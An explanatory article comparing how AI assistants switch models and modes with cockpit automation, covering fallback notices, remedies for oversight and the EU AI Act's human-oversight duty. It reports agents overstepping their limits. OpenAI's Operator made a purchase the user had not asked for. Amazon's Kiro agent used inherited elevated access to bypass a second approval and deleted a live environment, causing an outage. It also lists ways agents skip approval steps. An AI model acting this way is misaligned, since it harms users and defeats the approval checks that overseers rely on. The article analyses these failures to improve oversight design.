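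Anthropic's classifiers also check the files and search results that Claude reads, so a document the user never opened can trigger a fallback to another model. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, but someone who typed a harmless question may struggle to work out why, and editing the question won't help.

The active target is the assistant's current goal and the settings it is working under. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He wanted information, but the agent's active target was a purchase. An indicator that read "buying" instead of "searching" might have prompted him to stop it, though a model's name would not have helped.

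Whether a fallback to a less capable model matters depends on the task. It makes no practical difference to somebody who wants a shorter email, and Anthropic says its Opus models should answer most legitimate blocked requests well. But the fallback could ruin a comparison between models. A change of model is a reason to check whether the answer is still good enough for the purpose, just as returning bars are a reason to reread the annunciator.

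AI assistants resemble cockpit automation most closely in how they change. Their modes change indirectly, users don't look at the labels, and functions return after an interruption. Turley's assurance that ChatGPT will name its model when asked has the same weakness as the cockpit's mode annunciator, because people who don't expect a change have no reason to ask.

It holds less well for the system behind the display. An airliner's modes have names and written rules, even if the manuals simplify them. OpenAI names its models and thinking levels but publishes no complete account of what each does, and it adjusts them without changing the name. It also warns that thinking times are not comparable across models, so a user can infer little about "High" on one model from "High" on another. A pilot can study the rule that governs a mode reversion, but nobody outside OpenAI could have studied the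 GPT-5 router in that way, and the router's behaviour changed with training.

The other large difference is time. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually stop, check a source and come back the next day, which the crew of flight 447 could not do. Someone using an agent loses that advantage and may have less time than a pilot.

### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

Providers and researchers have proposed several ways to make these changes easier to judge, but most of the evidence is about the problem rather than whether these proposals work.

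| Remedy | Where it exists or who proposes it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A label naming the model that answered | Claude after a fallback; ChatGPT on hovering, since 2025 | Neither company's help pages report a test with users |
| A notice when the model changes | Claude's apps | No reported test |
| An indication of uncertainty | Rismani and colleagues | They propose it but did not test it |
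| Approval before an action | Many agents | Wang and colleagues found incidents in which it failed |
| Pausing until the user decides | Claude, with automatic switching turned off | No reported test |

Users are more likely to see a notice than a label, because a notice appears at the moment of the change and doesn't depend on the user looking for it. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, make a similar but more general recommendation that important signals should stand out from everything else on a display and that the display should emphasise changes from the usual state. They drew their 14 rules from about 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them. The trial tested whether designers could apply the rules, but not whether users of the resulting designs make fewer mistakes.

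Claude's pause is the strictest form of notice because the user must edit the message or send it to another model before the conversation can continue. The pause is off by default, so the people most likely to miss a notice are also unlikely to have turned it on.

An AI assistant's stated confidence can make bad advice look better, just as a confidence display in an aircraft can make a bad command look better by giving the data a high rating. If the same language model writes both the answer and the confidence figure, a single error can also corrupt both.

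Wang and colleagues list four ways that approval before action, seemingly the most natural safeguard for agents, can fail: the agent skips the step, the step doesn't cover the one operation that matters, the agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or people begin to approve everything. The third failure happened at Amazon in December 2025. Its Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it avoid the second approval that changes to a live system normally required. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

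Pressing a button to approve an action does not ensure that a person has checked it. The A340 pilot re-engaged his autopilot without checking its mode, and someone approving an agent's fortieth request of the day is unlikely to be more careful. It would probably work better if the agent asked for approval less often, rather than at every step, and stated each time what will change and whether it can be undone.

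Wang and colleagues put more weight on what the agent can do. If it has no permission to delete the backups, it does not matter whether the user was paying attention. Like removing the flight director bars during a stall warning, this protects people who have misunderstood the situation. However, somebody must decide in advance which actions are too dangerous, and an agent with very narrow permissions is less useful.

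An experiment on labels and notices would cost much less than one in a flight simulator. Researchers could change the model partway through a task for some participants and leave it alone for others, with and without a notice, and plant errors in both conditions. They would then ask participants which model they thought they were using, and count how many good and bad answers they accepted. The group with no change is needed for the same reason that a test of pilots needs sound guidance as well as unsound.

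### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly.

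The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't mention a change of model, but it would be hard to argue that overseers understand a system's limits if another model can replace it without their knowledge. Meeting the duty with an explanation alone seems risky, because the better-informed participants in Rismani and colleagues' experiment did no better at catching errors.

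The duty does not cover most everyday use of an assistant, because the Act applies it to particular purposes rather than to models above a certain capability. For example, an employer's software for ranking job applications is high-risk, but an assistant that helps an applicant write the cover letter generally is not.
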